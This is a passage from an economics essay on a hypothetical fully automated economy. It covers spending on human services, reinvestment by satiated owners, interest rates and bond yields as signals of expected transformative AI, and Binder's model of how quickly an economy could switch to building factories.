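Prices follow the value of the last unit. When the quantity of machine goods doubles, total spending on them falls relative to spending on human services only if each unit loses more than half its value. If each unit loses exactly half, the shares stay constant, and if it loses less, machine goods take a growing share. A loss of more than half corresponds to an η above 1, and most estimates suggest η is in that range, so this condition is plausible.

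Human services are also a luxury in this example. When K is 5, someone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys none, while a very rich person spends about five-sixths of any extra money on them. Trammell cites Hubmer (2023), who found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. But workers' share of national income still fell as the country grew richer, because companies kept finding new uses for capital.

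Many growth models give a different result from Trammell's example. In Restrepo's (2025) model, people may keep some non-essential work for themselves, but labour's share of income still tends to zero as computing power expands. Trammell thinks standard models underrate human services because they treat machines and consumer goods as a single kind of output. In such a model, labour can keep its share only if people are still needed to make machines too. He still expects the models to be roughly right about labour's share in practice.

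One of Trammell's reasons is that human services take time. He would pay not to watch most films, even most of those he would somewhat enjoy, because they take time from other things. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. If an hour of machine-made entertainment were good enough, people would not give it up for a human performance, even a free one. Trammell grants that sport and chess may be exceptions, since people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play better.

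He lists other things that could compete for people's money. Some, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts, are as scarce as human time. Others are useful mainly for beating a rival, so people never have enough of them as long as the rival keeps buying. Advertising, lawsuits, cybersecurity and weapons are all to some degree like this. Many people would also pay a great deal for extra years of life.

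Both of these alternatives reduce labour's share of spending, but only a contest over cybersecurity gives owners a reason to build machines, because it needs more computers and power stations every year. Money spent on beaches goes to whoever owns the coast, and no factory can produce more beaches.

### Would a shift to human services stop factories from growing?

A concert uses a musician's time but very little steel or electricity, so robots could keep multiplying while people spent most of their income on concerts. If the value of machine goods fell steadily with an η of 1.5, owners with a 60 percent return and a 2 percent discount rate would still reinvest 64 percent of the machines' net output in more machines. Investment would shrink as a share of all spending, but only because concerts had become so expensive relative to machine goods.

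Saving up machines to buy concerts later would work badly, because the economy as a whole can't store concerts or produce more of them. In Trammell's example, a unit of human services costs about 5.5 units of machine goods when K is 5 and about 810 when K is 10. If everyone doubled their machines to see more concerts, the price would rise 148-fold and nobody would see any more than before. So people would have a reason to build more machines only if they wanted what those machines can make.

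Wages would be much higher if owners spent heavily on human services. Musicians and carers could then buy machine-made goods even after their employers had all they wanted. Their spending could support demand for machines until they also had enough.

### Why satiated owners might save too much or too little

In Imas's model of a slump, owners who already have all they want leave most of their extra income unspent, and machines stand idle. Imas told Patel that output would shrink this way only if there were a hard limit on what the rich want and their savings did not become investment. He thinks this combination is unlikely.

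Satiation has the opposite effect on an owner who plans ahead and cares only about consumption. Such an owner builds machines in order to consume more later. If later consumption is worth very little, the owner has little reason to build them and may as well consume the output now.

To see how this works, suppose the owner's wellbeing from consuming c dollars a year is −exp(−a × c), where a measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. This has the same shape as the machine-goods part of Trammell's formula. The Euler equation, which balances a dollar consumed now against a dollar invested, becomes

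e^(−a × c₀) = e^(r−ρ) × e^(−a × c₁)

Taking logarithms gives c₁ − c₀ = (r − ρ)/a. Consumption rises by a fixed number of dollars each year, whereas with a constant η it would rise by a fixed percentage. Each dollar of capital yields r dollars a year, so to pay for the increase the owner has to add the same amount of capital each year, (r − ρ)/(a × r) dollars. As income grows, this amount becomes a smaller share of it, so the reinvestment rate tends to zero.

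For example, take an owner with a million dollars, a return of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.02. Suppose that every extra $215,000 of yearly consumption halves the value of a further dollar. The owner reinvests $300,000 in the first year and in every later one, so income rises by $180,000 a year:

| Year | Income | Consumption | Share reinvested | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.6 million | $0.3 million | 50% | 0.30 |
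| 5 | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | 20% | 0.12 |
| 10 | $2.4 million | $2.1 million | 12.5% | 0.075 |
| 20 | $4.2 million | $3.9 million | 7% | 0.043 |
| 50 | $9.6 million | $9.3 million | 3% | 0.019 |

Income first doubles in three years and four months, and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. An owner who kept reinvesting half their income would have an income of $12 million after ten years, five times as much. Better machines would barely change the amount reinvested, which would never exceed about $310,000 a year even if the return rose without limit.

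This owner consumes the whole of every increase in income, while the satiated owners in Imas's model consume only a fifth of it. The models differ in what owners can do with money they hardly need. In the forward-looking model, they spend all of it on consumer goods or machines, so factories stay busy and growth fades without a slump. In Imas's model, they leave some of it unspent. Real owners might spend some of this money and leave the rest in the bank, especially in a downturn, when that is easier than finding something else to buy.

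Owners who want wealth without limit would keep investing even if they wanted no more consumer goods. Suppose they started with half the capital and always reinvested half their income, while the owners in the table held the other half of the capital. The economy's reinvestment rate would fall from 50 percent to about 39 percent after four years, then recover to 44 percent by year ten, when the owners who want unlimited wealth would hold 83 percent of the capital. Widespread satiation might therefore slow growth only temporarily, provided that a substantial minority of owners kept wanting more wealth.

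Satiated owners might also become generous. By year ten, another dollar of consumption is worth only 0.3 percent as much to the owner in the table as it was at the start. The owner would lose almost no satisfaction by giving that dollar away, and much of the world would still want what the machines could make.

### What nobody has measured

Economists know very little about how much more people would buy if nearly everything became cheap. On Patel's podcast, Imas said the profession lacks data on how demand responds to prices and on how much people would pay to keep a human involved. He suggested offering people versions of the same service, some performed entirely by machines and others with a person doing one task. For instance, a doctor might deliver the diagnosis while machines did everything else.

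The few experiments on this question have had mixed results. Imas described one in which people could buy an art print made either by a person or by AI. When only one copy existed, they valued the human's print much more than the AI's. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human's print but about the same as before for the AI's. He thinks a unique print makes buyers feel a connection with the artist.

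*Creative destruction* (2026) reports a market experiment with games in which buyers showed no such preference. They were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they knew that no human had been involved. The difference between the premiums was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither experiment tested care or live performance, where the person is a larger part of what the customer is buying.

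Better surveys would help with services that already exist, but they can't measure demand for a drug or pastime that nobody has invented. Even for a familiar good, tastes can change too much for a forecast to last. Fouquet and Pearson calculate that if British demand for light had risen in proportion to income and to the fall in price, each person's use would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century, but it grew about 220-fold. By the same rule, use would have grown 500-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew about 50-fold.

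## How high would interest rates go?

Interest rates in a robot economy would rise to nearly the return on machines, because anyone with money to lend could buy machines instead. If machines earned 60 percent a year and a bank lent at 5 percent, a customer could borrow a million dollars to buy machines, pay $50,000 in interest and keep $550,000. The bank would have more borrowers than it could fund, and nobody would deposit money at 5 percent when they could buy machines themselves, so it would have to raise its rates. Lenders might accept a little less than 60 percent, because a loan is usually safer than a factory and less work.

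The same rate also has to suit people deciding how much to save. In the Ramsey model, consumption grows at (r − ρ)/η a year. Rearranging this gives what economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + η × growth

The discount rate, ρ, compensates savers for waiting. The second term compensates them for being repaid when they are richer and an extra dollar is worth less to them. With a discount rate of 0.02 and an η of 1.5, owners who earn a return of 0.60 a year let their consumption grow at a rate of 0.387 a year. The rule then gives an interest rate of 0.02 + 1.5 × 0.387 ≈ 0.60, so savers and builders agree on the rate.

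If the interest rate were only 30 percent, the same owners would want their consumption to grow by 19 percent a year. They would spend more now and lend less, while builders would try to borrow as much as they could. Competition for the few loans would push the rate back up to 60 percent.

In today's economy, more saving would lower the return on capital, and interest rates with it. In a robot economy, the return would stay the same, so more saving would speed up growth without changing the interest rate, at least until land or energy ran short.

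### Robots and haircuts

An interest rate compares goods now with goods later, so it depends on which goods people count. Suppose one robot can turn itself into two in a year. A person who lends a robot can then ask for two back, which is a rate of 100 percent in robots. Suppose also that robots lose 45 percent of their price in terms of haircuts by human barbers. Someone who gives up 100 haircuts to buy a robot has two robots a year later, each worth 55 haircuts. The investment has turned 100 haircuts into 110, a return of only 10 percent:

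1 + rate in haircuts = (1 + rate in robots) × (robot's price next year / robot's price now)

1.10 = 2 × 0.55

On Patel's podcast, Trammell gave a more extreme example, in which each robot becomes 100 robots in a year. He said the interest rate would be 10,000 percent measured in robots, but that the price of robots might be falling very fast. If it fell by 98.9 percent, the rate measured in haircuts would again be 10 percent. Models with a single kind of output can't show the difference between these two rates.

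The Ramsey rule explains why the interest rate measured in human services could be so low. If people get as many haircuts next year as this year, an extra haircut is worth about as much to them then as now. Lenders repaid in haircuts therefore need compensation only for waiting, so their rate is the discount rate, ρ. In the earlier numerical case, consumption of machine-made goods grows by 0.387 a year, which lowers the value of an extra unit by 1.5 × 0.387 = 0.58 a year. Subtracting this from the return of 0.60 leaves a rate of 0.02 in haircuts. A rate of 10 percent in haircuts would mean that owners had a discount rate of about 0.10, perhaps because they feared a catastrophe.

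The real interest rate in official statistics is somewhere in between, because statisticians measure inflation with a basket of many goods. The table below uses the same example of robots that double and lose 45 percent of their price, and assumes other machine-made goods get cheaper at the same speed.

| Share of human services in the basket | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 50% | 48% |
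| 90% | 17% |
| 100% | 10% |

If people came to spend most of their money on one another's work, the official interest rate would gradually fall, even as the machines kept doubling every year. Someone who wanted machine-made goods would still do extremely well by saving. Trammell described high interest rates and falling prices as two forms of the same thing, since either way a small amount of savings buys a lot more next year.

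### Cheap machines that wear out quickly

High interest rates would also change what people build. Take a machine that costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, and a flimsier one that does the same work, costs $60,000 and lasts five. To cover its price with interest, each has to earn this much a year:

| | At an interest rate of 5% | At an interest rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 machine, lasts 30 years | $6,400 | $60,000 |
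| $60,000 machine, lasts 5 years | $13,600 | $37,900 |

At a 5 percent interest rate, the durable machine costs less than half as much to use as the flimsy one. At 60 percent, it costs 58 percent more, because income in the distant future is worth almost nothing today. At that rate, five years of service are worth 95 percent as much as thirty.

In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder expects builders to accept cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Companies chose today's equipment when real interest rates were about 5 percent, so they built it to last. But in an economy that doubles every year, output would grow more than a billion-fold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock by the time it was old. In Binder's model, making a machine 10 or 20 percent cheaper shortens its life only a little, but deeper cuts shorten it more,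 and every kind of equipment has a physical limit.

He combines this with three other changes. Builders would leave out offices and everything else that exists only for human workers, managers would run average plants more like the best ones, and factories would use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage. Together, the four changes raise his maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 1.28 a year, which cuts the doubling time from a year to six and a half months. Both growth rates assume emergency use of plant and fast construction, and leave out the rising cost of mining. Binder considers the savings on offices the most certain of the four and is less sure about durability, because engineers would have to determine the limit for each kind of equipment.

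Old technology might even come back. Per ton of steel, a mill in 1947 used many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery. Replacing those workers with machinery made sense when labour was expensive, but with cheap robots the old mill would be the better investment. According to Binder, the maximum growth rate of the American economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Combining the best methods from any year between 1947 and 2017 with most of the other changes gives growth rates of up to about 1.8.

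All of these changes would raise the return on capital as well as growth, so interest rates would rise further. That would make durable equipment even less attractive and penalise slow construction. If a company pays for a project upfront and waits two years for it to open, the finished project has to be worth 1.1 times its cost at an interest rate of 5 percent, but 3.3 times at 60 percent. Rail tunnels and large dams would be very hard to finance unless robots could build them much faster.

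### Houses, old bonds and government debt

If the rent never rises, a house that brings in $30,000 a year after upkeep is worth $600,000 at an interest rate of 5 percent and $50,000 at 60 percent. Robots could also build new houses cheaply, which would hold down the rent on existing ones.

Land is different because nobody can make more of it. If the rent on a plot rose by 55 percent a year, a buyer who required a 60 percent annual return would still pay 20 times the current annual rent. A beach might well keep its value this way, but the land under an ordinary house might not, since much of its value comes from being close to other people. Patel doubts that such closeness will matter much in an economy where machines do the production.

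Owners of long-term bonds would lose far more than most homeowners. An inflation-linked bond that pays $3 a year for 30 years and then repays $100 is worth $100 at a real interest rate of 3 percent. If the rate jumped to 60 percent, the bond would be worth about $5, because $5 invested in machines would also earn $3 a year.

Governments would gain what these bondholders lost. If a government owed a year's worth of output in long-term debt at a low fixed rate, that debt would shrink quickly relative to the economy, which would be 48 times as large after ten years of 39 percent annual growth. But new borrowing would be extremely expensive. If all its debt carried 60 percent annual interest, the same government's taxes would have to exceed its non-interest spending by 21 percent of output to keep the debt from growing faster than output.

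The years before full automation might be even harder, because interest rates could rise before tax revenue did. With a real rate of 10 percent and growth of 2 percent, the government would need a surplus of 8 percent of output, and it would not yet have an enormous robot economy to tax. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* already describes a mild form of this problem, in which technology companies borrow so much that they push up the interest rates the American government pays.

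### Should long-term rates rise before the robots arrive?

Long-term bond yields would rise long before any robot factory existed, because investors who expected higher interest rates would sell their bonds. Suppose they were certain that the real interest rate would stay at 3 percent for ten years and then jump to 60 percent. A 30-year bond with a face value of $100 and a 3 percent coupon would be worth only about $30 today. At that price, it would yield about 11 percent a year if held to maturity.

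Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to look for signs that investors expect transformative AI. They consider both AI that raises world growth above 30 percent a year and AI that causes human extinction. With an η of 1 and a discount rate of 1 percent, per-person growth of 1 percent implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent.

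Before full automation, a higher expected risk of extinction should also raise interest rates, because it raises ρ. An extra 5 percent chance of extinction each year adds about five percentage points to the rate. Once machines can reproduce at a fixed return, fear of extinction would mostly slow growth instead.

People seem to respond to their own life expectancy. Chow and colleagues cite a study from Malawi in which people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment became available. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is weaker evidence that people respond to dangers that threaten everyone. In a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people seemed to save less where they thought nuclear war was more likely, but the countries also differed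 in many other ways that could have affected saving.

Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to share prices as a signal because fast growth could raise or lower share prices. Companies may earn more, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, a share is worth 1/(r − growth) times this year's dividend, where r is the interest rate. With an η of 2 and a discount rate of 0.02, a share is worth 25 times the dividend when growth is 2 percent, but only about three times when growth is 30 percent. Extinction would also wipe out shareholders, and the public might not be able to invest in the company that builds transformative AI.

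### How closely do interest rates follow growth?

To test the link, Chow and colleagues used yields on inflation-linked bonds, including British ones since 1985 and American ones since 1999, and forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real interest rates were between 0.2 and 1 point higher, or 0.53 points on average. Expected growth accounted for at most 27 percent of the variation in real rates, and in several tests it accounted for only 1 or 2 percent.

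Taken literally, a response of 0.53 means that η is about 0.5, well below nearly all the estimates from studies of saving and risk. Errors in the forecasts would bias the figure downwards, and Chow and colleagues do not put much weight on its exact size. But even at 0.53, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 15 percentage points to the real interest rate. However, it is risky to extend a pattern from small changes in ordinary growth to a change this large. Andrews and Farboodi, who study how bond yields respond to AI news, also list five studies that found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates.

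Chow and colleagues also discuss cases in which fast growth would not raise interest rates. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's, everyone growing richer together would not make an extra dollar less valuable. New goods could have a similar effect by giving people more reasons to want money later. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects to the original argument on the ground that economic growth "is not really one thing".

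These objections apply mainly before full automation. People who still valued extra consumption highly would save more, but once machines could do all the work, their saving would no longer hold interest rates down.

### A race to own the machines

Households might also save because they think wealth will determine who controls AI. Caleb Maresca models this in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). When transformative AI arrives in the model, it takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. In the main version, a household that is 10 percent richer at that moment gets 10 percent more of the AI labour. Growth then rises from 1.8 to 30 percent a year.

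Maresca calculates interest rates before the arrival, using two sets of forecasts of its timing. One is based on the work of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and the other on predictions from the website Metaculus, which give more weight to an early arrival.

| | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour shared equally, Cotra | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| AI labour shared equally, Metaculus | 3.1% | 5.7% |
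| AI labour shared by wealth, Cotra | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| AI labour shared by wealth, Metaculus | 16.3% | 12.5% |

If everyone will get an equal share of AI labour, interest rates depend only on expected growth. Long-term rates rise, but the one-year rate barely changes because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. If shares depend on wealth, each household saves more to get ahead of the others. Gross saving starts at about 80 percent of output, and the extra capital lowers the return on machines. Interest rates stay high anyway, because a household that lends money gives up the chance to hold capital and claim more AI labour with it. Since all households save the same amount, none gets ahead, and all would have been better off agreeing to save less.

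Maresca's model gives owners a reason to invest before machines can do all the work, whereas in the model of Chow and colleagues people save less because they expect to be rich. Neither prediction matches the present, since Americans consume four-fifths of output and real interest rates are nowhere near 10 percent. Maresca deliberately assumes that ordinary households share the forecasts of people who follow AI closely, although in reality they do not.

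The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour, so one household's gain is another's loss. In a self-expanding robot economy, owners could build more machines. Being rich early would still help, because an early fortune has longer to grow. But a late investor could buy machines that earn as much per dollar, so the race to build wealth early would be less intense unless early owners could shut others out, for example by controlling the land or the government.

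### What bonds do when AI companies release new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at American bond yields around 15 releases of AI models in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The typical yield fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point between 15 trading days before a release and 15 trading days after. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell too, so a change in expected inflation does not explain the fall. Long-term yields should have risen if investors had learned that explosive growth or extinction was closer.

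In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a fall in yields of this size means that the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.2 percentage points. Doom is extinction, and bliss is growth so fast that nothing is scarce. Both affect bond prices in the same way, because money is useless in either case. If η is 2, the same fall could instead mean that expected growth fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower yields, but it should affect distant years more than near ones, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of that.

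Investors may have found the new models disappointing, or they may have been impressed and expected AI to harm growth. Some Metaculus forecasts of AI progress moved earlier around the releases, so at least those forecasters were not disappointed.

Chance or unrelated news could also explain part of the result. In an earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases with thousands of sets of random dates. For government bonds of ten years or more, random dates produced average changes as large as the real ones only 2 to 3 percent of the time. With a window of five days on each side, the figure was 11 to 12 percent. The longer windows contain a lot of other news, and many of them overlap, because fifteen windows add up to 465 trading days in a two-year period that had only about 500. Three of the releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023,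 so one large move in the bond market could count three times. The evidence remains thin, although Andrews and Farboodi still found falling yields when they left out some releases or controlled for other news.

In a similar, more recent episode, the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10 percent on 15 October 2026, even though two reports showed higher inflation than expected. In *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, Yardeni (2026) attributed the fall to worries that AI would hurt the economy. On that day, at least, investors seem to have seen AI as a threat to growth and bought bonds for safety.

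### Real interest rates in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first made their argument. The ten-year real yield in the United States was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. By early December 2026 it was 2.95 percent (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). If the whole increase came from higher expected growth, the Ramsey rule with an η between 1 and 2 would imply 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. That would be a strong productivity boom, but far slower growth than in a robot economy that doubles every year or two.

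Some observers think bond yields may reflect an expected productivity boom. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports that Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, considers this a possible reason for rising long-term yields. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, argues that traders have become more confident about growth in general. He thinks yields are still low, given that American incomes and spending are rising by about 7 percent a year before inflation.

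Heavy borrowing could produce the same rise without any change in expected growth, because investors will hold many more bonds only if the bonds pay more. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the highest real yields in more than a decade to bond sales by AI companies and governments. By mid-August 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds that year, about twice as much as in all of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). The American government was expected to borrow about $1.9 trillion over the year.

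*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was in real yields, so expected inflation explains little of it. The economist Tom Lawler compared three statistical models of the rise over the year, and all three attribute much of it to investors expecting higher short-term interest rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). Investors could expect higher rates because they forecast faster growth, or because they think the central bank will have to restrain an economy overheated by AI investment and government spending.

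### Why are rates not higher?

The simplest explanation is that most investors don't expect a robot economy within the life of their bonds. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues wrote that either transformative AI is probably decades away or markets are badly underestimating it. Someone who believed the second could borrow for 30 years at today's rates and invest in machines or AI companies. If enough people did this, long-term rates would rise. Some of the AI companies now selling bonds are making roughly this bet.

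Investors might also expect a robot economy but think it would do little to provide the things they want to buy. The inflation-linked bonds in these studies are indexed to the price of a basket of consumer goods, so they could pay a modest real rate if human services came to dominate that basket. But today's basket still contains plenty of cars, food and clothes, so this expectation can't fully explain a yield of 3 percent.

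Fear could hold rates down as well. When growth is uncertain, people save as a precaution, and the Ramsey rule gains a third term:

r = ρ + η × expected growth − (η²/2) × variance of growth

With a discount rate of 2 percent, an η of 3 and expected growth of 10 percent, the first two terms give an interest rate of 32 percent. Uncertainty would bring it down to 2 percent only if the standard deviation of growth were about 26 percentage points, which implies a one-in-three chance that consumption falls in any given year. That much risk seems too high for a whole country, but it may be realistic for a worker who could lose their wages to a machine.

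Maresca has since built a model in which people's circumstances differ, and it reverses the usual prediction that faster growth raises interest rates. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. Maresca therefore warns against using long-term bond yields to judge whether investors expect transformative AI.

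If he is right, a robot factory could earn a very high average return while safe bonds paid almost nothing. Lenders would demand about what the factory earns only if they thought lending was about as risky as owning the factory. People who feared losing their wages, or owning shares in the wrong robot company, might accept a far lower rate from a government that was certain to repay them. A robot company's founder would still have to offer investors much more.

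Slower changes also affect interest rates. Chow and colleagues point out that populations have aged and retirements have lengthened, which leads people to save more and tends to lower rates. These changes are too small to hide the effect of a widespread belief in 30 percent growth, but they could easily hide the effect of a weak one. If investors thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the real rate would jump to 60 percent in ten years, and cared only about average payoffs, the yield on the 30-year bond would rise from 3 percent to just under 3.4 percent. Ordinary news can move yields almost that much. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) records a rise of 0.29 points in the ten-year real yield between 6 and 16 November 2026.

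## How quickly could an economy built for consumers switch to building factories?

Owners who expected a return of 60 percent a year would want to buy machines at once, but few would be for sale at first. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output today, compared with 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and metals are almost as scarce. If Americans stopped eating out and saved the money, many restaurant kitchens would sit idle, but steel output would not rise because their equipment cannot make steel.

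Suppose that 2 percent of a country's capital can make machines, and that this part can double itself every nine months. Even if people saved every dollar they earned, the country's capital would grow by only 2 percent in the first nine months, because only that part can make machines. If it kept doubling, it would equal 32 percent of the original capital stock after three years, and the whole stock would have doubled after a little over four years. Most of the growth would come in the last year and a half.

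### Growing from a small seed

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple case. Each year, investors divert a share i of the existing economy's output, Y, into a separate group of automated factories, which reinvest everything they make. If K is the capital of this new sector and g is its maximum growth rate, the sector grows by what it builds for itself plus what investors send it:

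dK/dt = gK + iY

Starting from nothing, and with Y constant, its capital after t years is

K = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If that takes capital worth v years of output, it happens when K = vY. Substituting this and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × v / i)

The share that investors divert appears only inside the logarithm, so it has a weak effect. With capital worth three years of output, roughly the American ratio, the first doubling takes this many years:

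| Share of output diverted (i) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Binder treats 13 percent of output as a rough upper limit on what could be diverted, because that is the share that now goes into buildings, equipment and housing. The rest of the economy makes things that an automated factory can't use. At a growth rate of 0.6, diverting a tenth as much delays the doubling by only about four years. In 2025, 0.1 percent of American output was $31 billion. Companies were spending about twenty times that share of output on AI in early 2026. A few rich investors could therefore start the process without persuading anyone else to save.

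The diverted share measures what the old economy contributes to the new sector, whereas the reinvestment rate, s, is the share of the new sector's own output that its owners decide to reinvest. If they consumed half of that output, the sector would grow at 0.3 a year instead of 0.6, and the slower growth would continue long after the old economy's contribution had stopped mattering.

A capital-to-output ratio of three probably overstates the wait. If the new machines return 60 percent a year, capital worth only 1.7 years of output is enough to match the old economy. With 13 percent diverted, output then doubles in 3.6 years instead of 4.5. But the formula assumes that investors can immediately turn their money into the right mix of machine tools, furnaces and power stations, which they could not do.

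### Moving to the fastest-growing mix

Binder's main model divides the American economy into 71 sectors. A planner decides how much each sector produces and which kinds of capital to build. No sector can produce more than its existing plant allows, but the planner can leave plants idle. Machines do all the work at the costs in Part 1, and production methods stay the same. In the basic version, people consume what they do now, foreign trade stays constant, and new plant starts working at once.

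A planner's best long-term strategy barely depends on what people eventually want. According to the turnpike theorem, which goes back to a 1958 book by the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow, someone planning far enough ahead should first move to the mix of industries that grows fastest, stay near it for most of the period, and switch to the desired goods only towards the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey will go out of their way to use a motorway. Even a planner who wanted only shoes would start with steel and machine tools, because a larger economy could later make far more shoes.

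Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. Utilities take the longest to double because every industry needs power, and power stations are expensive and already make up a large part of the economy. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start small.

If plants keep their present hours, utilities take 4.3 years to double, 1.9 years to double again and 1.5 years to double a third time. If plants run around the clock, the three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. Running existing plants for longer hours saves so much time because it is the only way to get more machines before anyone builds new factories.

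Demolishing existing buildings and equipment to reuse their parts would help much less. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of this capital, much of it in housing, shops and hospitals, which a fast-growing economy needs less of. When Binder lets the planner demolish these, utilities double at most a few months sooner, even if almost nothing is wasted. People are still using most of this capital, and a house contains little that is useful for building a turbine. Asking people to delay buying cars and appliances also makes almost no difference, since durable goods are less than 2 percent of consumption.

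### How much does saving matter in the first few years?

Binder also tries fixed gross saving rates, provided nobody's consumption falls below today's level. The table shows how many years utilities take to double and quadruple their present output, with plants running around the clock.

| Gross saving rate | Twice, no delay | Twice, half-year delay | Twice, one-year delay | Four times, half-year delay |
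|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 8.5 |

The delay is the time between paying for new capital and getting any use from it. Binder expects it to average 0.3 to 0.5 years in a robot economy. At a saving rate of 50 percent, a half-year delay adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, while cutting the saving rate to 30 percent adds only one more year.

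At a saving rate of 20 percent with no delay, utilities still double in just under six years. Americans already invested 21 percent of their output in 2025, so the first doubling would require investors to buy different things, not to save unusually large amounts. Much of today's investment replaces old capital or builds houses, whereas the planner builds power stations and machine tools. The planner also has spare capacity from the start, because plants that now close at night stay open.

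Saving more than about 70 percent barely speeds up the first doubling. At that rate, the machinery and metal plants are already running at full capacity, and most of their output goes into growth. Giving up more consumption would free hotel rooms and restaurant meals, which can't be used to build steelworks.

The owners' patience matters more later on. With a half-year delay, the second doubling takes 1.9 years at the highest saving rates, 2.3 years at 50 percent and 3.2 years at 30 percent. Once the economy has the right industries, its growth rate is close to s × r, so the owners' choice of how much to save has its full effect.

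People would not have to become poorer to save this much. If consumption stays at today's level while output grows, the saving rate rises above 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long. However, an economy could not immediately raise consumption of everything, because several industries already sell their entire surplus to consumers and have nothing left for expansion. If consumption stands still for one year and then grows fairly quickly, utilities double in about 3.2 years instead of 2.4. People who save 60 to 80 percent end up consuming more than people who save little, usually within a few years.

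Real investors would be slower than a planner who knows exactly what every industry will need. They would also have to learn how to build with robots, which Binder accepts could add time. Because the model has only 71 sectors, it counts tractors and chip-making equipment as the same kind of machinery, so it can't show a shortage of one particular machine, such as the lithography tools needed for the most advanced chips. However, companies would probably have built many robots and power stations before AI could do every job, which would shorten the transition.

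Four to five years is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the first doubling, though delays in building the first factories could easily add several more.

### Why goods might become more expensive first

Binder expects manufactured goods to become more expensive at first, although robots should eventually make them very cheap. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. A company building a robot factory would compete for steel with people who wanted cars, and the supply of steel could not increase much for a year or two. Higher prices would make it worthwhile to reopen idle plants and run others for longer. Binder thinks factories might employ more people during this boom, because extra workers would be valuable until there were enough robots.

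High prices could guide a market towards the planner's solution. Suppose a machine tool costs $100,000 and makes $80,000 worth of new tools a year after other costs. If a shortage triples the price of tools, it also triples the value of what the machine makes, so the return stays at 80 percent as long as other costs triple too. Now suppose a baker earns $20,000 a year from a $100,000 oven. If the price of ovens triples and the price of bread stays the same, the return on a new oven falls from 20 percent to less than 7, and the baker will probably keep the old one. Scarce machinery would therefore tend to go to companies that use it to make more machinery, without a planner having to send it there.

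This period would be uncomfortable for households, because the boom could raise prices and interest rates on new loans while AI pushed down wages in office jobs. A government could protect them with cash payments, but these would not increase the supply of steel, so the extra household spending would compete with investment until new plants opened.

A market might also fail to start the boom at all. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy that can settle down with either a little AI capital or a lot. AI capital moves income towards owners who save heavily, and their saving lowers interest rates, which helps sustain the larger amount of capital. But if the economy begins with little AI capital and investors value companies correctly, it stays at that low level. A spell of excessive optimism can move it to the higher level, and the extra capital remains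 after share prices fall.

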